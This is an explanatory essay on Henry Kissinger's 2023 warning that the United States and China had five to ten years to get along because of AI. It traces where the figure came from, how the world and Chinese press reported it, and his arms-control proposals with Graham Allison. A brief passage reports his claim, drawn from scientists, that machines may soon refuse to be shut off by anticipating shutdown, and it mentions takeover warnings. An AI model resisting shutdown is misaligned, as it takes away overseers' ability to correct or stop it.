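# Kissinger's 2023 warning that the United States and China have five to ten years on AI

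## What Kissinger said, and where "five to ten years" comes from

In May 2023 Henry Kissinger, the 99-year-old former American secretary of state, warned in an interview with The Economist that artificial intelligence (AI) was making the rivalry between the United States and China more dangerous, and that the two countries had little time to find a way of living together. The magazine's report on the interview, published on 17 May, put the time left at five to ten years. Kissinger does not give that figure in the text of the conversation, which the magazine also published.

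Kissinger served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state, and for a time held both posts at once. Born a German Jew, he arrived in New York in September 1938, aged 15, fought in Europe with an American infantry division and taught at Harvard before Nixon hired him. In 1971 he went secretly to Beijing to prepare Nixon's visit the next year. Before then, he recalled at The Economic Club of New York (2023), the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw had met 162 times, and each meeting had stalled on the same demands about Taiwan. In the notes to its podcast *Kissinger on avoiding world war*, The Economist called him one of the most influential and controversial diplomats of the 20th century. He died on 29 November 2023, six months after the interview appeared.

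He had made his name in the 1950s with *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, a book that grew out of a study group at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank. Much of what he later said about AI borrows from nuclear strategy. Arms control means agreements between rivals to limit weapons or their use, or to exchange information about them. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. A surprise attack then wins nothing, because the victim's surviving missiles, especially those on submarines, would destroy the attacker. This condition holds only while each side has some weapons that are hidden or out of reach.

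### Kissinger on AI before the interview

Kissinger became interested in AI in his nineties. At a conference on transatlantic issues, he nearly skipped a session on AI but stayed to hear a speaker describe a computer program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Bove (2023), in the Fortune article *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.*, places this at the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, which Kissinger attended at the invitation of Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman. Kissinger's own account implies it was 2015.

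That account opens *How the Enlightenment Ends*, the essay Kissinger wrote for The Atlantic in 2018. In it he worried that AI would produce results nobody intended, change how people think and what they value, and reach good decisions without being able to explain them. The essay is more about philosophy than strategy. He did not name China, and his closest reference to the rivalry was a remark that other countries had made AI a national project while the United States had not. He treated machines that turn on their makers as a theme of science fiction, and thought it more likely that a machine would misread its instructions. In 2021 he published *The Age of AI* with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They argued that AI was about to set off revolutions across human society, and asked whether anyone was ready.

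Kissinger brought the rivalry with China into his comments on AI in April 2021, in *Henry Kissinger on the political consequences of the pandemic*, a conversation with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. He said he could not imagine cultural life as we know it surviving a war between major countries with significant AI. Either side might in theory be able to win an all-out AI conflict, he said, but both should decline to try and should limit the contest by "some kind of understanding". He called this a task and not a detailed programme. He also described himself as a student of AI who had known nothing about it five years earlier.

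Kissinger then began to discuss AI in the language of the nuclear age. During the war in Ukraine, he told the German magazine Stern that China concerned him more than Russia because the United States and China were adding AI to an existing power to destroy humanity. Speaking at Washington National Cathedral in November 2022, he called AI the new frontier of arms control and described competition without limits as "a mad race for some catastrophe", Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*.

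On 7 May 2023, ten days before the Economist interview came out, CBS (2023) broadcast a conversation between Kissinger and the journalist Ted Koppel. Kissinger focused on the speed of AI. A machine might recommend a course of action to a president in a crisis, and the president's staff would have no time or means to check it. The South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily reported the broadcast under the headline *Kissinger: "AI Poses Risks in Wartime"*. Kissinger told Koppel that he was trying to call attention to AI, as he had once done for nuclear weapons. But he also saw a difference between the two. In earlier arms races, he said, "you could develop plausible theories about how you might prevail", and nobody could yet do that with AI.

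Kissinger had already given most of the warning before The Economist interviewed him, but neither his 2018 essay nor his conversation with Döpfner included a deadline.

### The interview and its texts

Kissinger talked with The Economist for over eight hours across two days in late April 2023. The magazine published its report online on 17 May as "Henry Kissinger explains how to avoid world war three" ("the article"). It also published a lightly edited text of the conversation, "A conversation with Henry Kissinger" ("the transcript"). Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief, and her deputy, Edward Carr, presented a podcast drawn from the interview that kept to China, AI and weak American leadership. The print edition of 20 May ran the article over four pages under a different headline, *How to prevent a third world war* (2023).

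In the article, the figure appears in the magazine's own prose, not in a quotation from Kissinger. The article attributes to him the view that the fate of humanity depends on whether America and China can get along, and that the progress of AI "leaves them only five-to-10 years to find a way". The subheading gives a slightly different upper limit, saying that the two countries have "less than ten years".

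In the transcript, it is the interviewer who says that "five to 10 years was the horizon". Kissinger does not dispute this. When the interviewer asks how much time is left, he instead says that the technology will become "more and more dangerous when combined with the other factors ...".

The figure is therefore a paraphrase of a view that Kissinger seems to have accepted, and it should not be printed as a quotation. Asia Business Daily printed it as one the same week, with Kissinger urging in the first person plural that war be avoided "within 5 to 10 years". He quite possibly did say something similar. The interviewer's "was" seems to refer to an earlier exchange, which the editors could easily have cut from more than eight hours of talk. Because the podcast is also a selection, only the full recording would settle the matter. Kissinger was asked about precisely this point and had every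 chance to correct the journalist's number. That he let it stand is evidence that he held the view, though weaker evidence than if he had volunteered the number himself.

Kissinger's last book, *Genesis*, gives some support for the five-to-ten-year range from outside the interview. He finished it shortly before his death, with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie as co-authors. Reiss (2025), reviewing the book for The Spectator in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, says the three warn that humanity has a decade "at most" to get things right. That is close to the upper end of the magazine's range, but it is a joint statement about humanity and AI in general, so it cannot show that Kissinger had five to ten years in mind in April 2023. On 23 May 2023, six days after the article came out, he covered much of the same ground at The Economic Club of New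 York without mentioning any number of years.

The two spans also concern different things, since "within five years" is a forecast about technology and "five to ten years" is a deadline for politics. *AI Could Supercharge China-USA Conflict, Affect Possible World War 3* (International Business Times, 2023) reported the first as a forecast that AI could become a key factor in national security in that time. Counted from the interview, the first span ends in spring 2028 and the second runs to spring 2033. One guess is that the two are connected because the governments need to settle their relations by about the time the weapons arrive, or soon after, but Kissinger does not spell this out in his answer. He was making a judgement about several dangers combining, and did not derive it from any measure of progress in AI.

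The two countries have that time to "get along", which is much vaguer and broader than signing a treaty on AI. Kissinger did want the two governments to talk about limits on military AI, but the deadline in the article applies to their whole relationship, including Taiwan. His conversation with Döpfner gives the best idea of what he meant. He said there that coexistence depends on neither side seeking to destroy the other, and on each placing coexistence ahead of "a quest for domination". By that standard, a year without an AI treaty would not be a failure, and signing one while preparing for war would hardly count as success. Asia Business Daily wrongly presented the figure as a prediction that war will break out in five to ten years.

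### Why he thought AI makes the rivalry worse

Kissinger began by saying that the United States and China were in the "classic pre-World War I situation", in which neither had much room for political concession and any disturbance of the balance could have catastrophic consequences. He said each had convinced itself that the other was a strategic danger. In a second article for Fortune, *Henry Kissinger says the U.S. and China...*, Bove (2023) quotes him as adding that military confrontation between two such powers had historically been inevitable.

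Kissinger argued this part of his case most fully and over the longest time. His December 2022 essay *How to avoid another world war* took up the historian Christopher Clark's phrase that Europe's leaders "sleepwalked" into a war none of them would have entered had they foreseen its result. He told the Economic Club that he always urged people to read about July 1914, when no country intended to go to war and all of them dragged each other in. By 1916, he said, the leading powers wanted peace but had lost too many men to know how to go back. His lesson was that accident and momentum can lead to war, so it does not require either the United States or China to want one. His claim that such confrontations were historically inevitable is much weaker, as he offered little support for it. He did not need it, since he immediately added that mutual assured destruction and AI made this time "not a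 normal circumstance".

Leaders today, unlike those of 1914, can foresee the result of a war between nuclear powers, and this restrains them. If AI only made war more destructive, it should restrain them further. Kissinger's remarks from the preceding year suggest why he thought otherwise. He had told Stern that AI creates a form of warfare of which nobody has any experience, and told Koppel that nobody had a plausible theory of how to prevail in it. Together, these remarks imply that AI again leaves leaders unable to foresee the result of a war, as in 1914, but with the destructive power of the nuclear age. Kissinger never set out this argument in one place.

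Kissinger also told The Economist that military history shows it was never possible to destroy all one's opponents, because of geography and inaccuracy. Those limits have gone, he said, and "every adversary is 100% vulnerable". In the version that International Business Times printed, the words tying this to AI are in square brackets, as an editor's addition, but he repeated the idea often enough to leave little doubt that he meant AI. At the Economic Club he said "the new technology" had made distance irrelevant and removed the difficulty of identifying targets. In October 2023 he told a charity dinner in New York that AI "removes all obstacles to accuracy and distance" (Griffin, 2023).

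Kissinger's argument here is incomplete. Long-range missiles had overcome distance by the 1960s. AI could add the ability to find targets, which matters a great deal because mutual assured destruction depends on some weapons staying hidden. If one side could locate the other's submarines and mobile launchers, it might hope to strike first and survive, which would give the other side a reason to fire early in a crisis. If both sides could still destroy each other whatever happened, total vulnerability would be no different from the old nuclear balance. Kissinger's phrase fits either case, but only the first would make war more likely. His "100%" is a figure of speech, and he gave no technical support for it.

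He then discussed weapons that pick their own targets. In the interview he only asserted that the technology is heading there. The reason this would be alarming, that machines act faster than people can check them, comes from the CBS broadcast. A government that trusts its machine's advice may act on a mistake, while one that insists on checking may lose time to a rival that doesn't. This recalls 1914, when governments lost control of events within weeks.

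Kissinger also held that the people building AI do not understand its consequences, and he had better grounds for this than the interview conveys. One of the three worries in his 2018 essay was the inability of AI systems to explain their decisions. He also wrote there that AI developers were no more experienced in politics and philosophy than he was in technology. In February 2023 he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the makers of the newest systems did not fully know what those systems could do. In The Economist interview he compared AI to the printing press, which spread ideas that helped to cause the wars of the 16th and 17th centuries. In 2018 he had cited the press more favorably, as the technology that let the Age of Reason replace the Age of Religion. Both comparisons are fair history, but neither helps much in judging how fast AI would change relations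 between two particular states. The wars also came generations after Gutenberg, which makes them an awkward precedent for a deadline of five to ten years.

He simply asserted two further dangers. The first was that machines could soon inflict "global pestilence or other pandemics". He said this capability was at its very beginning, but did not explain how a machine would do it. The second was that a point is now within reach "where the machines can refuse to be shut off", having anticipated a shutdown and built that possibility into their advice beforehand. He said many scientists of genius believe this, and "they know more than I do".

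This was a change of mind for Kissinger, who five years earlier had treated machines rebelling as a subject for science fiction. Specialists had become more worried too. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and scholars signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of advanced AI, and in early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, left Google and began to warn publicly that machines might take over. Kissinger was repeating what he had heard from people he respected, and his authority as a diplomat is no extra reason to believe it.

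Kissinger's case for an accommodation with China also does not depend on machines refusing to be shut off. Even if they never do, two armed rivals with little room for concession still face weapons they do not understand, with little time to reflect in a crisis. He had been thinking and writing about that problem since the 1950s. But the figure of five to ten years depends on how quickly AI improves, and for that he was again relying on the technologists.

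## How the world press and Chinese state media reported the warning

The Economist's article discussed the rivalry between the United States and China, AI, and a limit of five to ten years, and it gave AI as the reason time was short. Few later reports mentioned all three, and even fewer made that connection.

### The figure in the world press

Fortune covered Kissinger's fears about AI on 18 May 2023, the day after the article appeared, but left out his estimate that the United States and China had five to ten years. Bove reported his comments on machine-made pandemics and on machines that refuse to be shut off, and discussed them alongside ChatGPT and the prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human capabilities. Bove also included Schmidt's warning that week that the United States was only "slightly ahead" of China. The only timeframe Bove took from the interview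 was for Japan, which Kissinger expected to be heading towards nuclear weapons within five years.

In South Korea, Asia Business Daily turned the figure into a forecast of war. Its headline was "Third World War Within 5 Years", with conflict between the United States and China as the trigger. That means a world war by May 2028, which The Economist's article does not predict. The headline also does not match the story's first sentence, which gives five to ten years. Further down, the story mentions AI and Kissinger's proposal for talks on its military uses, but that passage does not connect AI with the figure.

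Re: Russia's *Realpolitik's creed* (2023), a review published on 31 May, came closer to the original warning. It gave advances in AI as one reason for the great powers to work harder to avoid conflict, and said the United States and China had to resolve their differences "within the next decade", the upper end of Kissinger's five-to-ten-year range. The Armenian outlet NEWS.am led with the claim that the two countries are the main threat to humanity. TASS, the Russian state news agency, focused more on what Kissinger had said about Ukraine and NATO.

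In October, news outlets around the world reported a second figure of "five years". Business Insider's *AI is the 'biggest challenge of our times'* (2023) said in the rest of its headline that humanity "could be replaced by machines in 5 years". It reported a new conversation between Kissinger and Döpfner, whose company owned Insider and the German newspaper Die Welt. Die Welt broadcast the conversation on its television channel.

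Kissinger's words, as quoted by Business Insider, do not support its headline. He said that machines would "certainly" be able to communicate with each other within five years, and that it would then become "almost a species problem" whether human beings could keep their individuality against such competition. The five years applied only to machines communicating. He left the outcome for humans open and gave no date for it, and he added that he thought humans could avoid ending up as the servants of machines. Benzinga's headline, *Former State Secretary Henry Kissinger Says AI Will Replace Humans*, then changed "could" to "will", although the article's first sentence still said "might".

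Kissinger had also cited five years for AI in May, so the figure was probably more than a passing thought. He did not give a date for a catastrophe in either conversation.

### Chinese state media

Kissinger spoke to Chinese audiences about AI on other occasions. Caixin's *China, U.S. Should Avoid Trying to Monopolize Tech, Kissinger Says* (2021) covered his speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that July, in which he said Beijing and Washington must keep talking and not seek hegemony if they were to develop AI safely. In a video speech to the Bund Summit, a financial conference in Shanghai, he said the two countries should regulate AI together without either trying to dominate, according to South China Morning Post's *Henry Kissinger warns US-China decoupling would harm AI governance*.

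TASS asked about the Economist interview twice at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing on 18 May, first on Ukraine and then on relations with the United States. The second question quoted Kissinger's view that the two countries are the greatest dangers to peace, and mentioned his advice that their leaders meet regularly and appoint a small group of advisers. Neither that question nor the answer, which the ministry published in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2023*, mentioned AI. In standard language for questions about the United States, Wang said that China wanted relations based on mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and "win-win cooperation", and hoped the United States would form a correct perception of China.

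State media covered the interview at greater length around Kissinger's hundredth birthday. Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, ran an editorial on 27 May under the headline *Kissinger's pragmatism and rationality are what US lacks most today* (2023). It contrasted him with members of Congress who, it said, could not find Taiwan or Tibet on a map. It also quoted the magazine's sentence about the fate of humanity as if Kissinger had said it. Asia Business Daily had made the same mistake, so it may not have been deliberate. After that sentence, the magazine's article turned to AI and the five to ten years, but the editorial left out both. Its reason for avoiding confrontation was the two countries' "immense and extensive shared interests".

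The next day, Global Times' news report *At 100, Kissinger still razor-sharp on China-US relations* (2023) quoted his comparison with the years before the First World War. It repeated the magazine's statement that competition for technological and economic pre-eminence alarmed him, but did not mention AI. In the same report, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences  discussed technology only to complain about American treatment of Huawei and TikTok. On 30 May, China Daily's *Rational US policy toward China ideal birthday gift for Kissinger* (2023) put the sentence about the fate of humanity into indirect speech, which is more accurate, but it also omitted AI and the time limit.

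The pattern continued after Kissinger's birthday. *A legend returns* (Liang, 2023), in the state magazine Beijing Review, listed climate change, geopolitical conflicts and recession as problems that needed both countries' efforts, but did not include AI. After Kissinger's death, Global Times' *May there be successors to Henry Kissinger in the US* (2023) again praised him at length without mentioning AI, though he had published an essay on AI arms control that October.

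These articles used Kissinger to criticize American policy, which probably explains the omission better than a ban on the subject would. A danger that both governments are creating does little to support the argument that Washington should change course. State media were willing to discuss the danger by the end of the year. In *China, U.S. share responsibility to cooperate on AI*, an opinion piece for the state news agency Xinhua after the two presidents' summit in November 2023, Xin compared AI to nuclear technology and said its misuse might threaten human civilization. Without naming Kissinger, Xin called for cooperation between the two countries and blamed American sanctions for obstructing it.

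One state media article included both AI and the five-to-ten-year figure. China Daily's *Meetings with Kissinger show willingness to talk* (2023), published on 24 July, excerpted an interview with Zheng Yongnian, a professor of politics at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen. The interview had first appeared on Xiakedao, a social media account run by the overseas edition of People's Daily. Zheng said Kissinger worried that relations might slide toward war in five to ten years if the current trend continued. "Of course we don't think so," Zheng added, "but this is true from the Western experience."

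Zheng, like the Korean headline writer, treated the figure as a forecast of war, though a conditional one. The excerpts offer little argument against it beyond suggesting that China can rise in its own way, without becoming another Soviet Union or United States. The two men disagreed less than it seems, since Kissinger also thought this rivalry could end differently from earlier ones. His reasons were nuclear weapons and AI, while Zheng's was the character of China's rise.

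Zheng reported Kissinger's view of AI quite accurately. Zheng explained that nuclear weapons had led the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate, and that Kissinger believed AI could be the basis for real negotiations between the United States and China. But Zheng presented this as a separate point and did not say that AI was why time was short.

Other Chinese scholars took up Kissinger's proposals on AI without repeating his time limit. In a tribute that Peking University republished from Global Times, Wang Jisi, an emeritus professor there, recalled visiting Kissinger in New York on 11 October 2023. Kissinger proposed that the two governments and private institutions hold talks and do joint research on the risks of AI, and he offered to coordinate the American side of the unofficial talks. *Fears over AI dangers are hindering the chance to create a better future* (Dong, 2023) says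 the two presidents' remarks on AI that November echoed his appeal. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, discusses his concerns about AI weapons at length in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, drawing on *The Age of AI*. Fu finds the book's history too Western and its solutions too few, but accepts its main worry. The essay also argues that American restrictions on technology show how little Kissinger's appeals reflect Washington's policy.

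None of the state media articles described here gives AI as the reason for the five to ten years. But there are few of them, and most are in English for foreign readers, so they are poor evidence of what readers in China learned from Chinese-language outlets.

The praise was also selective about China, omitting Kissinger's remark "You have to blame the Chinese too" and his insistence that the United States remain militarily strong. He had also told The Economist, as Bove reported, that India should strengthen its forces in case border skirmishes with China grew into an invasion. On AI, he had told Die Welt in 2021 that the United States must maintain a high level of performance, Sarah Zheng reported in *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*. Global Times did acknowledge that he was "first and foremost an American" and a staunch defender of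 American interests, but it did not tell its readers what he thought those interests required.

### Why Beijing valued the speaker

Kissinger's standing in China began with his secret trip there in 1971. The Chinese government calls him an "old friend of the Chinese people", which Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University describes as the highest courtesy it can give a foreigner. In the Lowy Institute's *China's view of Henry Kissinger*, Yi says that Beijing associates him with a four-decade settlement in which Washington accepted the Communist Party's authority, did not press its own ideology and gave sufficient assurances about Taiwan. Yi calls the Chinese tributes political nostalgia and reads them as a complaint about what American policy has since become.

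In 2023 the Chinese government made this preference clear. Its new ambassador, Xie Feng, arrived in the United States on 23 May and three days later visited Kissinger in Kent, Connecticut, to congratulate him on his birthday. In July Kissinger flew to Beijing, where he met the defense minister, Li Shangfu, on the 18th, the senior diplomat Wang Yi on the 19th and President Xi Jinping on the 20th. Li had refused to meet the American defense secretary weeks earlier. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and the climate envoy John Kerry also visited Beijing that month, but neither met Xi.

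Hong Kong Free Press reported that Xi received Kissinger in the building of the Diaoyutai State Guesthouse where Kissinger had met Premier Zhou Enlai in 1971, and told him that the two countries were "once more at a crossroads". Wang Yi said that American policy needed "Kissinger-style diplomatic wisdom and Nixon-style political courage". Dennis Wilder, a former China analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, told the news agency AFP that China deliberately receives people who might change Washington's views. Liang quoted this in Beijing Review and rejected it, saying that the Chinese public did not see the visit that way, though the public could be fond of Kissinger while officials tried to influence Washington.

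AI was not prominent in Chinese accounts of the visit. In *Kissinger's Recent Visit to China*, another commentary by a Tsinghua scholar, Sun (2023) called for official talks on technology and put them first on a list of steps the two countries could take. Sun wanted the talks to address American restrictions on Chinese technology and did not mention AI.

### Objections to Kissinger as a messenger

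Many people thought Kissinger was unfit to give moral warnings. Hong Kong Free Press noted that many regard him as an unindicted war criminal for expanding the Vietnam War into Cambodia and Laos, supporting coups in Chile and Argentina, and ignoring Pakistani atrocities in Bangladesh in 1971. The technology site Gizmodo had also raised the war-crimes charge that February, when it ridiculed his Wall Street Journal essay on AI. It called Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher "The AI Stooges" and pointed out that ChatGPT could not do elementary arithmetic. That objection, unlike the war-crimes charge, was about AI, but a chatbot's abilities in early 2023 are a poor guide to the following five or ten years.

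His business interests are more relevant. In 1982 Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft founded Kissinger Associates, a consultancy for corporate clients. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that its selling point was access to people in power in both Beijing and Washington, and that this explains why Kissinger resisted the turn against China. China Heritage's *Xi Jinping's Empire of Tedium* (2023) called him a "profit-hungry geopolitical consultant" on his centenary. Someone who earns money from good relations with China has a reason to exaggerate the danger of a breakdown and to think well of China's leaders. His opinion of those leaders matters because The Economist's readers had to rely partly on his judgement that they do not want to dominate the world.

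His worries about AI are harder to explain this way, because he had them before he connected AI with China. Readers can also check his claims about the technology without trusting him.

From the opposite side, *Are China and the US edging toward 'Henry Kissinger's war'*, an opinion piece in The Hill, blames the engagement Kissinger promoted for strengthening China's communist government and weakening the West. If that is right, it counts against his advice to seek an accommodation, but it does not make the danger smaller. If anything, a stronger and more hostile China would make it greater.

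Writers on the left also responded to the interview. In *Kissinger explains how to avoid a third world war*, published in the socialist Morning Star, Vandepitte asked whether the interview could point to ways of avoiding a catastrophic conflict. In *At 100 years old, Kissinger pushes back against demonizing China*, the former Canadian senator Douglas Roche (2023) wrote that he had "reviled" Kissinger for years over Cambodia and Chile, but he welcomed the call for permanent dialogue between the two presidents. Roche objected that Kissinger did not follow his own warning far enough, and asked why he would not call for the abolition of weapons of mass destruction if AI may take them out of human control.

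## The case for AI arms-control talks that Kissinger built on the warning

Kissinger's proposals in the interview were modest compared with the danger he described. He wanted the American and Chinese presidents to reach a private understanding, appoint a few advisers to stay in touch, and begin telling each other about new military technology. Five months later he and the political scientist Graham Allison published a longer argument for such talks. They drew on the history of nuclear arms control but admitted that it is a poor match for AI.

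### The proposals in the interview

Kissinger's plan starts with a meeting between the two presidents. In The Economist's transcript, *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), he imagines the American president skipping the usual list of grievances, which both sides already know, and proposing that the two countries agree to try to avoid destroying humanity. Each president would then appoint a small group of advisers with quick access to their counterparts. The advisers would meet at fairly short intervals, and the presidents would meet once or preferably twice a year to review the agenda.

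Kissinger proposed that the United States and China ease tensions largely without announcing it. The United States would privately cut back proposals that treat Taiwan as a second China, and China would reduce its threats in the region. Kissinger doubted that climate change, a favorite subject for cooperation, would create much confidence between the two governments. He preferred to begin with Taiwan and technology.

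On technology, Kissinger wanted "baby steps towards arms control". The American and Chinese governments would begin by giving each other "controllable material" on what their newest technology could do, without giving up any weapons at this stage. "Controllable" might mean that each government decides what to release, or that the other side can check what it receives, as the similar word *kontrollierbar* can mean in Kissinger's native German. Under the first reading, a government could fill its disclosures with trivia.

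Kissinger thought both countries would need to harness military AI to a degree as a deterrent, according to extracts from the article in the blog post *100 years of Kissinger* (2023), so he did not want either to renounce it. He suggested William Burns, then director of the CIA, for the American group of advisers, along with an academic and "one great technical guy". He liked Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, for the technical role.

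Kissinger wanted talks about capabilities before any limits because of his experience in government. Arms control negotiations, he said, had let the United States and the Soviet Union learn about each other's forces and thinking. He recalled negotiating with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who wanted his minister of production to handle the technical side of an agreement. When Kissinger began to discuss what the weapons could do, the minister had a hysterical fit. The Soviets took him out of the room and brought him back, and he had another. Kissinger's side later wondered whether even Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, knew what Soviet weapons could do.

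The story supports his point even though the meeting got nowhere. The Americans learned that the Soviet Union might be keeping its military secrets from its own diplomats, which is useful to know before a crisis. The story also suggests a difficulty for talks on AI, where the negotiators may know equally little about their own side's systems. Kissinger thought the developers could not fully explain them either, because they had set out to build office machinery and ended up with machines that understood more than anyone had conceived. A government would therefore struggle to tell its rival what the technology will do.

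### The essay with Graham Allison

Kissinger and Allison (2023) set out the argument at length in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs on 13 October, less than seven weeks before Kissinger died. Allison, a Harvard professor and Kissinger's former student, had served as an assistant secretary of defense under Bill Clinton. He is best known for the "Thucydides's Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. The two men had spent two years discussing AI with technology industry leaders.

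The main lesson Kissinger and Graham Allison take from the Cold War is that enemies can find "islands of shared interests". Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to have the bomb, so they worked together on what became the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Each could become a target if terrorists obtained the other's weapons, so both had reason to describe their security practices to each other. They banned tests in the atmosphere because of radioactive fallout, and agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. In 1972 they limited missile defenses to reduce the temptation to strike first.

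*The Path to AI Arms Control* notes that the superpowers began to find these shared interests while they were still racing for superiority, as the United States and China are with AI. But the treaties limiting their main weapons came later, when both had good reason to think they could not win. By 1962, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike, yet the first treaty on missile launchers came ten years later. Neither government has a comparable estimate for AI. The nuclear precedent is therefore better evidence that rivals will talk during a race than that they will agree to limit the weapons they are racing to build.

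The essay also discusses a failed proposal from 1946, when the United States offered to transfer its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority that would be their only owner, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison see the same mistake in three proposals for AI: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish the technology, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for a global governmental body. They say each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They add that no great power has ever declined to develop a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

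Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This example of unilateral restraint is hardly encouraging, though, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own program.

Kissinger and Allison acknowledge that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons are "at least as significant as the ...". Governments led the development of nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and will probably give too little weight to national interests. Rivals can count nuclear weapons because they are physical objects, but AI advances in people's minds and in laboratories, and its deployment is hard to observe. AI also moves too fast for negotiations that take decades, as they did in the Cold War.

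They asked Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to talk privately, perhaps right after the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each president would explain how he personally assessed the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. An advisory group, including AI scientists from both countries, would prepare the next round. The group would resemble a track two dialogue, in which unofficial experts from rival countries talk alongside or in place of their governments. Its members would have no formal state endorsement, which makes the arrangement a little looser than the plan in the interview.

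At home, Kissinger and Allison wanted a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model. In the long run, they wanted an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. That proposal fits poorly with their criticism of Marcus. Perhaps they thought the IAEA was a more realistic model because it never took away the superpowers' weapons. If so, a similar agency for AI might leave the two leading countries much freer than the rest.

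The essay argues that the United States and China should start talking about AI arms control. It does not outline a treaty or name any weapon or military use of AI that the two countries should limit.

The essay does not repeat the five-to-ten-year figure. Its closest statement is that restraints must be in place before machines begin to set their own objectives, which "some experts" thought likely within five years, or by October 2028. That forecast is narrower than Kissinger's own "within five years" in the interview.

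It also describes a "narrow window of opportunity" for the United States and China to set the rules, because at the time only they had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. That window closes when other countries catch up, which may not coincide with machines setting their own objectives.

Allison kept making the case after Kissinger's death. Allison (2024) advised Americans thinking about AI to "consult history" and recommended starting with the essay. That December, Allison gave an interview to the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs. Peking University republished it as *中美有如“吴越同舟”,只有合作才能避免沉没* (2024), a title that compares the two countries to ancient enemies in the same boat. Allison said many Americans thought it futile to seek common ground with China before their own strategists understood AI, but answered that the United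 States and the Soviet Union had started talking when neither understood where nuclear technology was going. Each would have preferred to be the only nuclear power, but being one of only two was the next best thing, and this gave them a reason to cooperate against everyone else.

### The main objections

Limits on military AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software running on a drone, which engineers could change the day after an inspection. Kissinger and Allison raise this problem but offer no method of verification. They do want governments to continuously assess the mass computing capacity needed to train advanced models. That capacity is physical, so inspectors could in principle visit large data centers much as they visit uranium enrichment plants. Such visits would show who might be training powerful models,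 but very little about what an army does with them afterwards.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, published the same spring as the interview, also saw several features that make AI hard to control. They took this as a reason to begin early, with steps that would improve the chances of later agreements. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. But Wagman also treats restraint as rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained, and both sides would need some basis for that confidence. For now it is easier to choose measures that need no inspection, such as a hotline, which is useful even if neither government can look at the other's code.

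Private companies' involvement is a smaller obstacle to talks than it first appears. Private contractors built American missiles too, but the government was their only real customer, whereas AI developers sell to almost everyone and often know more about their products than the officials who would negotiate about them. In the interview, Kissinger proposed including someone like Nadella in the talks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly recommends that officials use the developers' expertise while staying aware of the companies' own interests.

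*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, describes AI's commercial origins as an advantage for arms-control talks. Because of those origins, some AI standards and testing practices are already public, and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to classified programs. This is a good argument where armies use commercial models, but it applies much less to secret systems built on top of them.

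The overlap between civilian and military uses rules out some kinds of agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think-tank CNAS, argues that an absolute ban on military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available and has countless other uses. Kissinger was not asking for such a ban, and governments can still restrict particular uses. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, for instance, does not affect any civilian product. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but inspectors can track enriched uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but a poor one, because the same chip can serve a hospital or an air force.

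For reasons like these, some specialists reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) repeatedly compared the two technologies but stressed that AI needs new frameworks for managing risk. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, is more hopeful, arguing that the reciprocity behind Cold War reductions could also remove some of the unsafe elements of the AI race. The critics' objections weaken the essay's title more than its recommendations, since two presidents can talk privately about AI whether or not it resembles a nuclear weapon.

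Kissinger told The Economist that opponents of talks would say the Chinese would "get a lot more information than they give" and use it to their advantage. He did not answer this objection directly, and went on to say that a war over Taiwan would destroy the island and the world economy. When the interviewer asked whether his approach was feasible, he called it necessary, admitted that it might fail, and said the United States must therefore be militarily strong enough to withstand failure. He seems to have accepted that China might gain more from the exchange, and to have thought the United States could bear the loss.

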